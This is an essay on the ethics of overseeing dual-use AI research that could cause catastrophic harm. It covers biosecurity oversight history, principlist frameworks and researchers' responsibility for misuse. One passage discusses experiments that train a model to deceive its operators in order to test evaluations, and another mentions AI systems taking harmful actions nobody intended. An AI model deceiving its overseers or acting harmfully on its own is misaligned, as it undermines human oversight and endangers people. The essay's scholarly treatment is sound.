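# Ethical Principles for Overseeing AI Research That Could Cause Catastrophic Harm

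## What dual-use AI research is and why its oversight is an ethical question

Dual-use research is legitimate research whose results somebody could also use to cause serious harm. The term comes from arms control, where, according to the National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), it refers to civilian technology that also has military uses. Biologists adopted it for work such as the study of dangerous viruses, which can lead to both vaccines and weapons. More recently, researchers and governments have begun to apply it to artificial intelligence (AI), partly because some AI systems can help design toxins and viruses.

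Oversight of dual-use research means that someone other than the researcher examines a project and can attach conditions to it, delay it or stop it. Most existing rules concern biology laboratories. Much of the debate about overseeing AI research is over how far those rules, and the values behind them, fit work done on computers.

### From dual use to research of concern

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) gives a typical definition of dual-use research as research that has a legitimate purpose and generates knowledge, technologies or products that people can use for benevolent or harmful purposes. Almost everything fits this definition, including a chemistry textbook, so a committee that reviewed everything dual-use would have to review most of science. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large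 Language Models*, give the example of a kitchen knife, which every household needs and which is used in at least half of knife crimes. They observe that it would be very strange to hold the manufacturer responsible.

Two conditions narrow the idea of dual use, and the first is scale. Grinbaum and Adomaitis suggest reserving the term for technologies with a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm through malevolent or negligent use, which excludes knives. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, also distinguish between biological threats. Toxins and non-transmissible pathogens can hurt large groups of people, but the damage is self-limiting, whereas a transmissible pathogen can keep spreading long after its release. Catastrophic harm, at the extreme end of the scale, affects very large numbers of people and is hard or impossible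 to reverse, and a pandemic is the standard example.

The other condition is foreseeability. US policy covers only outcomes that a researcher can "reasonably anticipate", which the US government explained in 2024 as outcomes that experts in the field would expect with a non-trivial likelihood. The experts need not be confident that the outcome will happen, but an outcome they consider technically possible but highly unlikely does not count. This condition has a moral basis as well as a practical one, since people do not usually blame a researcher for consequences that nobody could have foreseen.

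Research of concern is the small part of dual-use research whose foreseeable misuse or failure could cause large-scale harm. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) required the threat to have "broad potential consequences". The 2024 definition omits "broad", so on its face it also covers harms of smaller reach, and a separate, stricter category covers pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Neither text sets a numerical threshold for significant harm or trivial likelihood.

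*Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports on an October 2024 workshop at which 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers went through the 2024 policy. Participants complained that key terms were unclear and expected that two institutions would interpret the same rule differently. Better drafting would help with some of this, but it seems unlikely to remove the problem, because deciding how much risk is too much is a value judgement.

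### Misuse and accident, research and deployment

Research can cause harm through accidents or through deliberate misuse. Biologists use the term biosafety for protection against accidents, such as an infected technician or a laboratory leak, and biosecurity for protection against theft, misuse and deliberate release. The two need different measures, because an air lock does little to stop an insider with a grudge, and background checks do nothing to prevent accidents such as a torn glove. Responsibility also differs, because the harm in an accident follows from the laboratory's own conduct, while in misuse another person's decision comes between the research and the harm.

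Misuse of AI takes familiar forms, such as someone asking a model for help with a weapon or stealing the model. Accidents are less straightforward. Some would be ordinary laboratory accidents that AI research causes indirectly. Pannu and colleagues point out that the only way at present to find out whether an AI-designed protein or gene sequence works is to make it and test it, so checking a model for dangerous abilities can itself create a biological hazard. Other accidents would have no close counterpart in biology. An AI system might take harmful actions that neither its developer nor its user wanted, and this failure in its behaviour would not require a breach of containment.

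Research is also distinct from deployment, which means putting the results to use in the world. At the workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Governance of Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences* (2018), Alta Charo of the University of Wisconsin–Madison divided a project into five stages: planning, funding, conducting the work, disseminating the results, and translating them into products. In biology, turning a published discovery into a product usually takes much more work. In AI, the last two stages can happen at once. When a university group posts a model's weights online (the numbers that training produces and the model needs to run), it publishes a finding and releases a working tool at the same time. Academic norms and incentives favour that kind of release, according to Pannu and colleagues.

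Legislators nevertheless rely on the distinction. The European Union's AI Act exempts models used only for scientific research. Pannu and colleagues want evaluation before deployment, while Brenneis (2025), in *Assessing dual use risks in AI research*, argues for measures early in the research process because AI is so difficult to govern. The two positions are compatible. But if developers intend to post a model's weights, an evaluation just before release is the last chance to change anything, and by then they have spent their money and want to publish their paper.

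### Three kinds of AI research

**Biological AI models** are trained mainly on biological data, such as genetic sequences, and built for work in biology. Evo 2, which models genomes, is an example. Pannu and colleagues took the experimental outcomes that already worry US policymakers, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, and matched each one to the AI ability that would correspond to it. They call these abilities "capabilities of concern". When they published in May 2025, they counted only one of their examples, generating viral variants that evade immunity, as fully realised and scientifically validated. Researchers had explored designing more toxic molecules only on computers. Foreseeing the risks of these models is fairly manageable, because an expert can tell from a model's purpose roughly where to look.

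**General-purpose AI models.** Large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text, can do many tasks that their developers never had in mind. Pannu and colleagues mention models that could direct laboratory robots although nobody had trained them to do so. Grinbaum and Adomaitis worry most about "unknown unknowns", the misuses that current tests do not cover. These make the foreseeability condition harder to meet, but I think it can still be met. Where successive models have become better at chemistry and biology, an expert can reasonably expect the next one to be better again. The expert cannot list its abilities beforehand, so the reviewer knows that there is a risk but not exactly what it is.

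Some experiments create a dangerous behaviour in order to study it. For example, a team might train a model to deceive its operators to find out whether existing tests would catch the deception. The nearest precedent is gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or enhanced property. Gillum and colleagues explain that the term covers a great deal of routine molecular biology, but people also use it for the much smaller number of experiments that make a pathogen more transmissible or virulent. Defenders of those experiments say they can teach us about viral evolution and vaccines. Critics reply that no protocol rules out human error and that safer methods might yield much of the same knowledge. Virologists answer that safer substitutes often miss the behaviour that matters. An AI researcher who builds a deceptive model would face versions of all these arguments.

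A single project can also involve more than one of the three. Language models can help inexperienced users operate biological models, and some laboratories now let customers run automated equipment remotely. Pannu and colleagues found no study of how such combinations change the risk. A reviewer who examines each model separately could approve them all and miss a risk that comes from combining them.

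### How biology came to review such work

In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences called for a pause in certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The Asilomar conference of 1975 considered whether to end the pause. According to the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), the participants agreed that most experiments should go ahead with safeguards. They set out four levels of containment, from minimal to high, and wanted the level to match the estimated risk. They deferred a few experiments altogether, including the cloning of DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. For most of the work, Asilomar was therefore closer to lifting a moratorium than imposing one, although later writers, including Grinbaum and Adomaitis, describe it as the source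 of a moratorium. The statement covers accidents but not deliberate misuse.

Misuse became a central concern after someone sent anthrax spores through the US mail in 2001. The National Research Council's 2004 study, known as the Fink report after its chairman, Gerald Fink, described a "dual use dilemma" in biotechnology, in which the same techniques serve medicine and bioterrorism. The report identified seven types of "experiments of concern", including making an infectious agent more lethal and making vaccines ineffective. It recommended that these experiments be reviewed by the biosafety committees that already oversaw recombinant DNA work at about 400 US institutions. The report favoured closer communication between scientists and government over a search for areas of research to prohibit.

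Federal policy followed eight years later, during a dispute over the publication of experiments with H5N1 bird flu. Under the 2012 policy, agencies had to look for research of concern among the projects they funded or conducted. A project came under review if it involved one of 15 listed agents and toxins and one of seven kinds of experimental effect. A 2014 policy extended oversight to universities and other research institutions, which reviewed work that their own researchers had identified as potentially worrying. In 2017 the White House recommended a further review before funding work that would create or use enhanced pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. The government also ended a freeze on funding for gain-of-function experiments that year.

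The 2024 policy merged these three, covered many more pathogens, and added voluntary guidance on computational models, including AI, that could directly enable the design of a dangerous agent. President Trump rescinded it by executive order before it was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, as Gillum and colleagues recount. In July 2026, a new policy that bans federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research replaced it, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

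### What carries over to AI, and what does not

The most useful practice AI oversight can take from biology is probably asking what a piece of work would enable. Biologists have long complained that lists of pathogens go out of date, and Pannu and colleagues recommend that AI evaluations test for capabilities instead of relying on such lists, starting with capabilities that could lead to a pandemic.

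Grinbaum and Adomaitis go further and translate the older biological categories into terms for language models in general. For example, an experiment that "disrupts immunity" becomes a model whose output outpaces fact-checking and watermarking tools. They conclude that all powerful generative AI research should be classed as research of concern. They do not want to prohibit it, and they value the label partly for the public attention it would bring. But a label that covers the whole field does not distinguish any of its research from the rest, which is much the same problem as a definition of dual use that includes kitchen knives.

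Other parts of the oversight system for biology fit AI badly because software is easy to copy. A person who wants a pathogen has to obtain a sample or make one, whereas anyone with a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The difference is one of degree, since the National Research Council already thought that governments could not lock up pathogens as they do fissile material. But the preferred safeguard at Asilomar was to use bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and nobody has an equivalent for a file on the internet. The closest substitute is managed access, in which a developer lets only vetted users work with the model, for example by keeping it on its own servers.

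AI research also needs no special laboratory, although turning a design into a virus still requires a wet laboratory, at least for now. Training a very large model does, however, take a great deal of computing power, which gives a government something physical to monitor. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report models trained primarily on biological sequence data if the training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> computing operations. The next administration revoked the order in January 2025.

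The largest difference may be who funds the research. US biosecurity policy has worked mainly through federal money, and an institution that ignored the 2024 rules would have risked losing its grants. Institutions without federal funds were only encouraged to comply. This gap was already contentious in biology. At the National Academies workshop, one participant objected that companies need not publish their research, and others answered that many had adopted voluntary measures. In AI, private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build many of the leading general-purpose models and have written their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The threat of losing a grant matters little to them, though it would matter more to the academics who build many of the biological models.

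Better institutions could close some of these gaps, but they would still need a clear aim. In both 2012 and 2024, the US government described the purpose of oversight as preserving the benefits of research while minimising its risks. A reviewer can often do some of both, but sometimes the same experiment or published model is the source of both the benefit and the risk, and then the stated purpose isn't enough to settle what to do. Technical evidence can narrow estimates of the likelihood and severity of harm, but it cannot settle how much danger to strangers a possible cure would justify, or whether to limit a scientist's freedom to publish because of a threat that may never materialise. Those are ethical questions, and any system of review involves answering them, openly or by default. Which values should determine what researchers may do, what they may publish and what they must stop?

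## The lists of principles and what a list can settle

Committees and philosophers have usually answered that question with a list of principles. A principle here is a general moral consideration, such as avoiding harm, that counts for or against an action without deciding the matter alone. The main lists share many principles, and differ more in the dangers they were written to address and in their advice for when two principles conflict.

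### Where the lists come from

Most of the lists draw on medical ethics. The *Belmont Report* of 1978, which a US commission wrote after abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study, named three principles for research on human subjects: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Soon afterwards the American ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed the four that medical schools still teach: respect for autonomy (letting people decide for themselves), non-maleficence (not harming others), beneficence (promoting others' welfare) and justice (sharing benefits and burdens fairly). Ethicists call this approach principlism.

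Selgelid (2016) points out in *Gain-of-Function Research* that the Belmont Report treated doing good and avoiding harm as a single principle. Separating them helps with dual-use research, because a project can do well on one and badly on the other. Autonomy is harder to apply to such research, because in medicine it works largely through informed consent, and nobody could ask everyone an escaped virus might infect for their consent.

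Selgelid proposed eight principles in a paper he wrote for the US National Institutes of Health during the pause in funding for certain gain-of-function experiments. An earlier list came after the J. Craig Venter Institute announced a bacterial cell with a synthetic genome in 2010. President Obama asked the Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues to consider what should happen next, and *New Directions* (2010), its report, set out five principles for synthetic biology and other emerging technologies.

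In *AI4People*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) compared six documents containing 47 principles for AI and found that the four medical principles covered most of the content. They added a fifth, explicability, which combines intelligibility (how does the system work?) with accountability (who is responsible for the way it works?). They also wanted non-maleficence to cover both accidents and deliberate misuse. Their list later became the basis of a scheme for grading experiments on deceptive AI.

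One of their six documents was the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a set of 23 principles from a conference of AI researchers. According to New Atlas' *Move over Asimov*, a principle entered the final list only if 90 percent of the scientists there agreed on it. This rule probably favours wording that few people object to.

The newest list has a narrower subject and a different kind of authority. More than 100 experts met at Asilomar in April 2026 to discuss AI in the nuclear and biological domains, and the conference's Secretariat then adopted seven principles based on their deliberations. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) presents them as a first statement that later meetings may refine.

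| List | Field | Principles | Guidance for conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauchamp and Childress | Medicine and medical research | Respect for autonomy; non-maleficence; beneficence; justice | Specify and balance; no fixed order |
| Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues | Synthetic biology and other emerging technologies | Public beneficence; responsible stewardship; intellectual freedom and responsibility; democratic deliberation; justice and fairness | No fixed order; only as much oversight as is truly necessary |
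| Selgelid | Gain-of-function research | Research imperative (an important question); proportionality; minimisation of risks; manageability of risks; justice; good governance (democracy); evidence; international outlook and engagement | Each principle is a matter of degree; weights should reflect the public's values |
| Future of Life Institute | AI research and development | 23 principles on research, values and longer-term issues, including safety, responsibility, shared benefit, race avoidance and the mitigation of catastrophic risks | No general rule |
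| Floridi and colleagues | AI in society | Beneficence; non-maleficence; autonomy; justice; explicability | No fixed order |
| Berke and colleagues | AI in nuclear and biological security | Human survival; human control of nuclear weapons; nonproliferation and stability; anticipatory risk governance by developers; responsible monitoring; global inclusion; no disinformation or attacks on facilities | Human survival comes first |

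The Presidential Commission and the 2026 Secretariat differ most sharply. The Commission held that dual-use risks alone are "generally insufficient to justify limits on intellectual freedom". The Secretariat wants the obligations of AI companies to reflect an "overriding priority of preventing extinction risks". A reviewer following the Commission would expect whoever proposes a restriction to justify it, whereas one following the Secretariat would probably expect the developer to show that the work is safe.

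Some of this disagreement may be about facts. In 2010 the Commission judged that synthetic biology was capable of limited achievements that posed limited risks, and it might have written differently about a technology it thought could cause a pandemic. It still addressed safety in its principle of responsible stewardship, where it called for risk assessment before and after a project, and for concern for children and future generations, who cannot speak for themselves. It also warned that too much restriction could stop researchers from developing safeguards.

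### What AI guidelines have meant by harm

Nearly every list includes "avoid harm" in some form, but not always with catastrophes in mind. The best evidence comes from a scoping review (a survey of what people have written on a topic) by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019). They found 84 documents with ethical principles or guidelines for AI and grouped related terms under 11 principles. Non-maleficence, for example, included mentions of safety, security, precaution and prevention.

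Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84 documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence in 60, and beneficence in 41. No principle appeared in all 84. The documents that explained what they meant by harm mainly described discrimination, violation of privacy or bodily injury. Some mentioned cyberwarfare and malicious hacking. Jobin and colleagues also record a few less common worries, such as damage to infrastructure or a loss of skills, but mass death is not among the harms they report.

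Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 21 major guidelines and reported that none of them discussed existential threats. This is not quite right, because his sample included the 2017 Asilomar principles, and number 21 on that list is a single sentence calling for planning and mitigation of "catastrophic or existential risks" in proportion to their expected impact. It does not indicate who should do the planning. Hagendorff also noticed that engineers had, or could develop, technical fixes for the most popular topics, such as privacy and fairness, which may help explain why catastrophe received so little attention.

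A reviewer of research of concern can therefore borrow the word "non-maleficence" from these guidelines but not much of the detail. Transparency is a different problem, because a reviewer may want to keep the details of a dangerous result from spreading. The extent of the problem depends on what the word covers. Floridi and colleagues limit explicability to intelligibility and accountability, but *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* explains that other writers extend it to disclosure more generally. A laboratory could explain to a regulator how its model works and who is responsible for it without publishing the weights.

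The counts do not show how much weight anyone gave to a principle. A document that mentions transparency ten times may still put safety first. The sample also leans towards rich countries. The US and the UK produced more than a third of the documents, and no African or South American country is represented on its own. The survey dates from 2019, so it cannot show whether later guidelines gave more weight to catastrophic harm.

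### Specifying, balancing and ranking

Jobin and colleagues found that the guidelines did not make clear how to resolve conflicts between principles. Some called for avoiding harm in all circumstances and others for weighing risks against benefits, and a reviewer cannot do both. Ethicists have developed several methods for handling such conflicts.

**Specification** means making a principle concrete enough to apply. "Do no harm" is little help to someone reviewing a biological AI model. With a rule like "Do not post the weights of a model that can design a more transmissible virus", the reviewer knows what to test for and what to forbid. Specification sometimes removes a conflict between principles. If a university decides that openness requires publishing its findings but not its model weights, it can often be both open and careful.

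People who agree on a general principle may not agree on a specific rule. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that each step from principle to rule needs its own justification, because agreement on the principle does not extend to the rule. A vaccine researcher could accept "do no harm" and still reject a rule against sharing model weights because her colleagues abroad need the model.

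**Balancing** means judging which principle matters more in the case at hand. Beauchamp and Childress treat none of their four principles as absolute, so one that prevails in one case can give way in another. According to *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (2024), they limit the reviewer's discretion by setting six conditions that any trade-off must meet.

Other fields have comparable limits. In public health ethics, a quarantine should restrict people's liberty no more than its purpose requires. Selgelid adapts this idea to laboratories, where a study is more acceptable the more confident we are that no safer research would do as much good. *Articulating the need to minimize moral incursions in research* quotes the European Union's test of proportionality, which requires a measure to be suitable for its aim, necessary to achieve it and not excessively burdensome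 for individuals. Such tests can rule out needlessly sacrificing one value for another, but they don't establish how small the chance of an outbreak must be for a faster vaccine to be worth the risk.

**Strict ranking** puts the principles in a fixed order, so that a lower principle counts only when the options are equal on the higher one. Reviewers would need to use much less judgement, but Mittelstadt notes that no universally accepted hierarchy of principles exists. The 2026 Asilomar list comes closest to one, but it calls human survival the "first priority" specifically for the deployment of AI tools and does not rank the other six principles.

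One can also treat every principle as a condition that a project must meet. Writers on public health ethics often do this for measures that restrict liberty. Selgelid thinks this approach is difficult to apply because it is often unclear what counts as meeting a condition, for instance how much evidence is enough. He prefers to judge how well a study satisfies each of his eight principles and place it on a spectrum from praiseworthy to unacceptable. A funder who uses his framework still has to decide where on the spectrum to stop funding studies.

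### One list, two verdicts

Selgelid invented figures to compare decision rules, and they also show how much depends on the method. In the example, scientists propose a gain-of-function experiment on H5N1 bird flu. Without the experiment, the virus has a 10 percent chance of evolving naturally into a pandemic strain and killing 100 million people. The expected death toll (probability multiplied by deaths) is therefore 10 million.

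The experiment has an even chance of producing control measures that would limit a natural pandemic to 40 million deaths. This reduces the expected deaths from a natural pandemic to 7 million. But the experiment adds a 1.1 percent chance of a pandemic through accident or misuse, which in the worst case would kill 2.5 billion people. Together, the accident and misuse scenarios add 2.66 million expected deaths.

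Two reviewers who apply the four medical principles to the same facts can reach opposite decisions. A reviewer who balances the principles might weigh beneficence, with 3 million expected lives saved, against non-maleficence, with 2.66 million expected lives lost. If she gives each life the same weight, the experiment should go ahead, unless autonomy or justice counts heavily against it. A reviewer who ranks non-maleficence first would refuse because of the 2.66 million expected deaths from the experiment itself.

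Putting human survival first, as the 2026 Secretariat does, would not necessarily settle such a case. The reviewer must refuse if the principle forbids any step that adds a new route to catastrophe, but she should approve if the aim is to minimise expected deaths from pandemics of every origin, because 9.66 million is fewer than 10 million. The Secretariat's text could support either reading. Its requirement that AI systems "never erode" barriers against nuclear and biological weapons is a prohibition, but it also calls protecting survival a priority, which looks more like a goal. So even a strict ranking must be specified further before anyone can use it.

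Ranking has a further problem with very small risks. Taken literally, it means that a one-in-a-trillion increase in the chance of catastrophe would outweigh any benefit. Its defenders would presumably set a threshold below which a risk does not count. But they would be balancing again when they chose that threshold, because they would have to consider what benefits they were willing to give up.

### Do principles change what people do?

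Mittelstadt objects to lists of principles mainly because AI developers lack the conditions that made such lists work in medicine. Doctors share the basic aim of protecting patients' health and have a duty to act in the patient's interest, whereas companies owe their main duties to shareholders. Medicine also has centuries of professional norms, and ethics committees and precedents that help doctors apply general principles to particular patients. Doctors can lose their licences for negligence, but most countries do not require software engineers to be licensed.

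He also argues that vague principles hide disagreement. People with incompatible ideas of fairness can sign the same statement about it and may discover the difference only when they have to decide a real case. A company gives up nothing by signing and can improve its reputation. Hagendorff adds that voluntary guidelines help companies suggest to legislators that binding rules are unnecessary.

The empirical evidence mostly supports them. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis which found that merely having a code of ethics had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only where organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture. Another study found that the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. These studies concern ordinary professional conduct, so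 they are only indirect evidence about research that could cause a catastrophe. But an unenforced code is unlikely to work better when a company has more money at stake.

Parts of the objection are weaker for research of concern. People disagree about what counts as unfair, but hardly anyone disputes that a pandemic is a harm. They are more likely to disagree about how probable one is and what would justify the risk. The point about enforcement applies more to AI companies than to university biologists, who could already lose their grants. The law has also changed since Mittelstadt wrote, notably with the European Union's AI Act, though the Act's exemption for research limits how much it helps here.

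Defenders of principles can accept most of this and reply that a list has a more modest purpose. *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* describes principles as a common vocabulary for discussing ethical issues. Mittelstadt grants that they have served this purpose in medicine, where doctors seldom appeal to the principles directly but work with policies and precedents that use the same language. He argues that principles are not enough on their own, and he wants to add independent audits, case studies of real systems and licences for developers of high-risk AI.

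A list can also help reviewers notice problems they might otherwise miss. In the bird flu example, the expected totals don't show who would die. A committee that had to report on justice would need to ask whether the people exposed to an escaped virus would ever receive the vaccine. If two members disagreed about the experiment, going through the principles would help them find out why. They might have different estimates of the chance of an escape, in which case better evidence could bring them closer together. Or they might agree on the chance but disagree about whether not causing harm takes priority over preventing it. Mittelstadt thinks people should welcome lasting disagreements of this second kind as a sign of serious ethical thought, but a committee still has to approve or reject the proposal.

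## Non-maleficence: responsibility for harm that others may do

Non-maleficence, the duty not to harm others, is probably the least controversial principle on any of the lists. In 2005 the InterAcademy Panel, a network of national science academies, applied it to research in a statement on biosecurity that the academies of more than 60 countries endorsed. According to the statement, scientists have an obligation to do no harm and should always consider the reasonably foreseeable consequences of their work. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* reproduces part of the statement.

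When someone misuses a researcher's paper or model, though, that person causes the harm, and is often a stranger to the researcher. A duty not to harm does not obviously cover the researcher's part in this.

### Doing, enabling, failing to prevent and risking harm

A virologist who works with a dangerous strain of flu does harm if she releases it herself. She enables harm if she publishes a method and a terrorist follows it. She fails to prevent harm if she notices a colleague taking samples home and keeps quiet. If she works behind a faulty air filter, she imposes a risk of harm on her neighbours, even if nothing escapes.

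Many people think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Enabling harm falls somewhere between the two, because the researcher does more than stand by, but the harm still depends on another person's decision. The philosopher Thomas Douglas, in a chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013), describes three reasons people give for counting such harm less heavily: that the researcher merely allows it, that she foresees it without intending it, and that she is at most an accomplice to someone else's wrongdoing.

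Douglas also suggests how to build a discount of this kind into an expected-value calculation. In the simplest case, with a benefit B of probability p and a misuse harm H of probability q, the discount is an extra weight w between 0 and 1:

expected value = p × B − w × q × H

Suppose a project is expected to save 100 lives and lead to 150 deaths through misuse. If a reviewer gives deaths from misuse full weight (w = 1), the project does more harm than good. At half weight, the 150 deaths count as 75 and the project goes ahead. Douglas does not recommend a particular weight, but he would start from equal weights and ask for an argument for any departure. He thinks the formula would at least make people state how much they think the researcher's intentions matter.

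Giving less weight to harm that others may do seems easier to defend for a researcher than for a public committee. A researcher may reasonably care about what she herself does. The committee's job is to protect people at risk, who have the same interest in staying alive whoever is to blame for the danger. The distinction between doing and allowing harm also does not always favour caution. *Dual-Use Research Debates and Public Health* points out that people can do harm by preventing research as well as by promoting it. A committee that stops a vaccine study does not cause the disease, but it takes an active step that leaves people without protection.

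### The argument for restraint, premise by premise

The argument that non-maleficence forbids some publications can be set out like this:

1. A researcher must not knowingly contribute to serious harm.
2. Publishing this result, or releasing this model, would contribute to serious harm.
3. The researcher can foresee that harm.
4. Therefore she must not publish the result or release the model.

**Must she never contribute?** The philosopher Seumas Miller, writing in the same volume as Douglas, defends a "no means to harm" principle that is close to the first premise. It holds that we should not foreseeably provide others with the means to do great harm intentionally, even if we don't want them to do it. Miller allows exceptions, such as giving guns to the police. He also builds in an assumption that the recipients will do great harm if they get the chance. With that assumption the principle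 is hard to reject, since few people would defend handing a gun to someone who has just said he will commit murder. But a scientist rarely knows that her readers will do great harm if they can.

Her ignorance is a problem for the whole argument. If "contribute" means that the work will lead to harm, the first premise is convincing, but she can almost never establish the second. If it means only that the work might lead to harm, the second premise is easy to establish, but the first would forbid chemistry textbooks. The argument works only if the duty is limited to contributions above some threshold of probability and severity. It then requires a judgement about risk, as Miller accepts his own principle usually does. *Ethical and philosophical consideration of the dual-use dilemma in the biological sciences* (Miller and Selgelid, 2008) reaches the suitably qualified conclusion that scientists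 should sometimes avoid well-intentioned projects when the potential for harmful misuse is great.

**How much does the work contribute?** Miller's main example is an Australian mousepox project. Scientists trying to control mouse plagues by sterilising the animals accidentally produced a highly virulent strain of the virus. The worry was that terrorists might do something similar with smallpox. They would still need the smallpox virus and considerable skill, so the published work would contribute an idea but leave most of the labour to them. An AI model can contribute more than a paper, because it may do parts of the work that the user doesn't understand. The contribution is smaller if somebody else would soon have published the same thing.

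Someone who makes a small contribution to a harm can still bear much of the responsibility for it. If five men each stab a sixth man once and he dies, Miller holds each of them fully responsible, even if no single wound was necessary or sufficient to kill him. But Miller thinks each of the many scientists who worked on the Human Genome Project has only minimal responsibility for its consequences. Most AI research is closer to the genome project, but a group that trains and releases a dangerous model has more responsibility, because its own decision gives other people access to the model.

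In *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, Douglas (2014) considers the objection that scientists cannot foresee the harm, because they do not know beforehand what they will discover, or they would not need to do the experiment, and they do not know who will use the discovery. Douglas answers that scientists are still not completely ignorant. If there is a clear route from a finding to a weapon, and known groups want such a weapon, misuse is more likely than if neither were true. He compares a government deciding whether to sell arms to rebels in a civil war. It can't predict where the weapons will end up, but few people would say that it may therefore ignore the question.

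### The wrongdoer's own choice

A critic could accept all this and still deny that the researcher is responsible. The terrorist is what philosophers call an intervening agent, someone whose decision comes between an earlier act and the harm. The critic blames him alone because he chose freely. Douglas quotes the Nobel laureate Roger Guillemin, who assigned the use and misuse of knowledge to "politicians, engineers and technologists" and not to scientists.

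The critic is right that the terrorist is the main wrongdoer. It would be unfair to blame the virologist as though she had released the virus, and if everyone had to answer in full for whatever others did with their work, few people would publish or manufacture anything. But the critic also assumes that there is a fixed amount of responsibility, so that none remains for her once the terrorist has his share. Miller thinks instead that an intervening agent can reduce the responsibility of the person who provided the means without removing it. Ehni (2008), in *Dual use and the ethical responsibility of scientists*, likewise analyses the problem partly in terms of complicity, an idea that only makes sense if two people can be responsible for one crime.

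Ordinary views about trade support Miller. Douglas observes that most people think an arms manufacturer should consider who is buying, and that they would expect the same of a company whose cleaning chemicals can also be used to make illegal drugs. Few people accept the defence that the manufacturer never fires the weapons and never wanted anyone to misuse them.

The comparison is imperfect because a manufacturer can turn away a suspicious customer, but a scientist who publishes openly cannot exclude dangerous readers. She also has no reason to suspect any particular reader. Managed access would put her in much the same position as the manufacturer and give her some of the same duties.

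Miller also distinguishes responsibility for a harm from responsibility for failing to take adequate precautions against it, and he thinks many dual-use cases involve the second kind. A developer who releases a biological AI model without testing it for dangerous abilities has done something wrong even if nobody misuses the model. Responsibility for precautions is more useful for oversight because reviewers can check precautions before an attack, when there is still time to protect people, but can assign blame only afterward.

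Miller accepts that researchers may have no responsibility for an outcome that is improbable, lies in the distant future and depends on many other people's decisions. This exception would presumably cover harm from early theoretical work on neural networks, but it would not cover harm from posting a model that designs toxins on request.

### Who should do the looking ahead?

Scientists might accept a share of the responsibility and still argue that someone else should do the assessment. Douglas calls this a division of moral labour. A defence lawyer argues for her client and leaves it to the legal system to produce just verdicts. A doctor does the best he can for his patient while institutions decide how to share out the budget. Similarly, scientists would pursue knowledge, and expert bodies would work out how people might misuse it.

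The arrangement has the advantages that two groups would not do the same work, people with expertise in security would do the assessing, and they could often assess a whole type of research at once. Miller's discussion of competition suggests another advantage, since companies compete for profit and university scientists for status, and either kind of competition can distort their judgement about their own projects.

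Douglas argues that the division works only if both sides do their part, and in 2014 he judged that the institutions governing science mostly did not. Most funders did not consider misuse, and research ethics committees generally looked at how scientists carried out a study, not at what others might do with the results.

*Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) found signs of a similar gap in AI. It reports a 2022 survey of people working on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Of the 48 who completed the survey, 77 percent considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46 percent thought about it often or always. Nearly a third took no steps to prevent misuse of their work, and only 37.5 percent felt positive about the support their institutions gave them. The sample is small, and more than 200 other people started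 the survey without finishing it, so the percentages may not hold for the field. Still, they are what one would expect if researchers and institutions were each leaving it to the other to prevent misuse.

The other difficulty is that, even with excellent regulators, a scientist could make a quick check with little effort in the rare cases where the risk is clear and severe, and she might catch something the regulators had missed. Douglas therefore allows scientists to ignore possible misuse except in those cases. He admits that this will disappoint anyone hoping to escape the problem, because a dual-use dilemma normally arises only when the risk is clear and severe.

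### Kuhlau's five conditions

The Swedish bioethicist Frida Kuhlau and three colleagues proposed a more exact test in 2008. On their account, scientists have a duty to prevent a harm when five conditions hold:

- preventing it falls within their professional responsibility;
- they have the professional capacity and ability to prevent it;
- it is reasonably foreseeable;
- it is greater than the benefits of the work;
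- a wrongdoer could not achieve it more easily by other means.

Kuhlau and her colleagues used the conditions to assess duties that others had proposed for life scientists. They considered a general duty to prevent bioterrorism too demanding. They found duties to consider the possible negative effects of one's research, protect dangerous material and report suspicious activity more reasonable. The Ethics Blog's summary of Kuhlau's later dissertation also includes a readiness to occasionally limit the spread of results.

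The capacity condition may be harder to meet than it looks. *Between Scylla and Charybdis* questions the common picture of scientists as "gatekeepers" who control data that travel in separate packets along a single path. If data instead spread gradually and through many people, one scientist may lack the control that a duty to withhold data presupposes.

The condition about benefits seems mistaken if read literally. Suppose a model would bring enormous benefits and a smaller but still terrible risk, and its developer could remove most of the risk with a week's work. Under the condition, the developer would have no duty to do that work, because the harm is not greater than the benefits. It would be better to compare the harm with the burden of preventing it.

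### Do good intentions count?

None of the five conditions refers to the scientist's intentions. The InterAcademy Panel states explicitly that a good conscience does not justify ignoring possible misuse. Kaffee and colleagues define dual use as the malicious reuse of work developed without harmful intent. Under that definition, no dual-use researcher intended harm, so intentions cannot distinguish acceptable projects from unacceptable ones.

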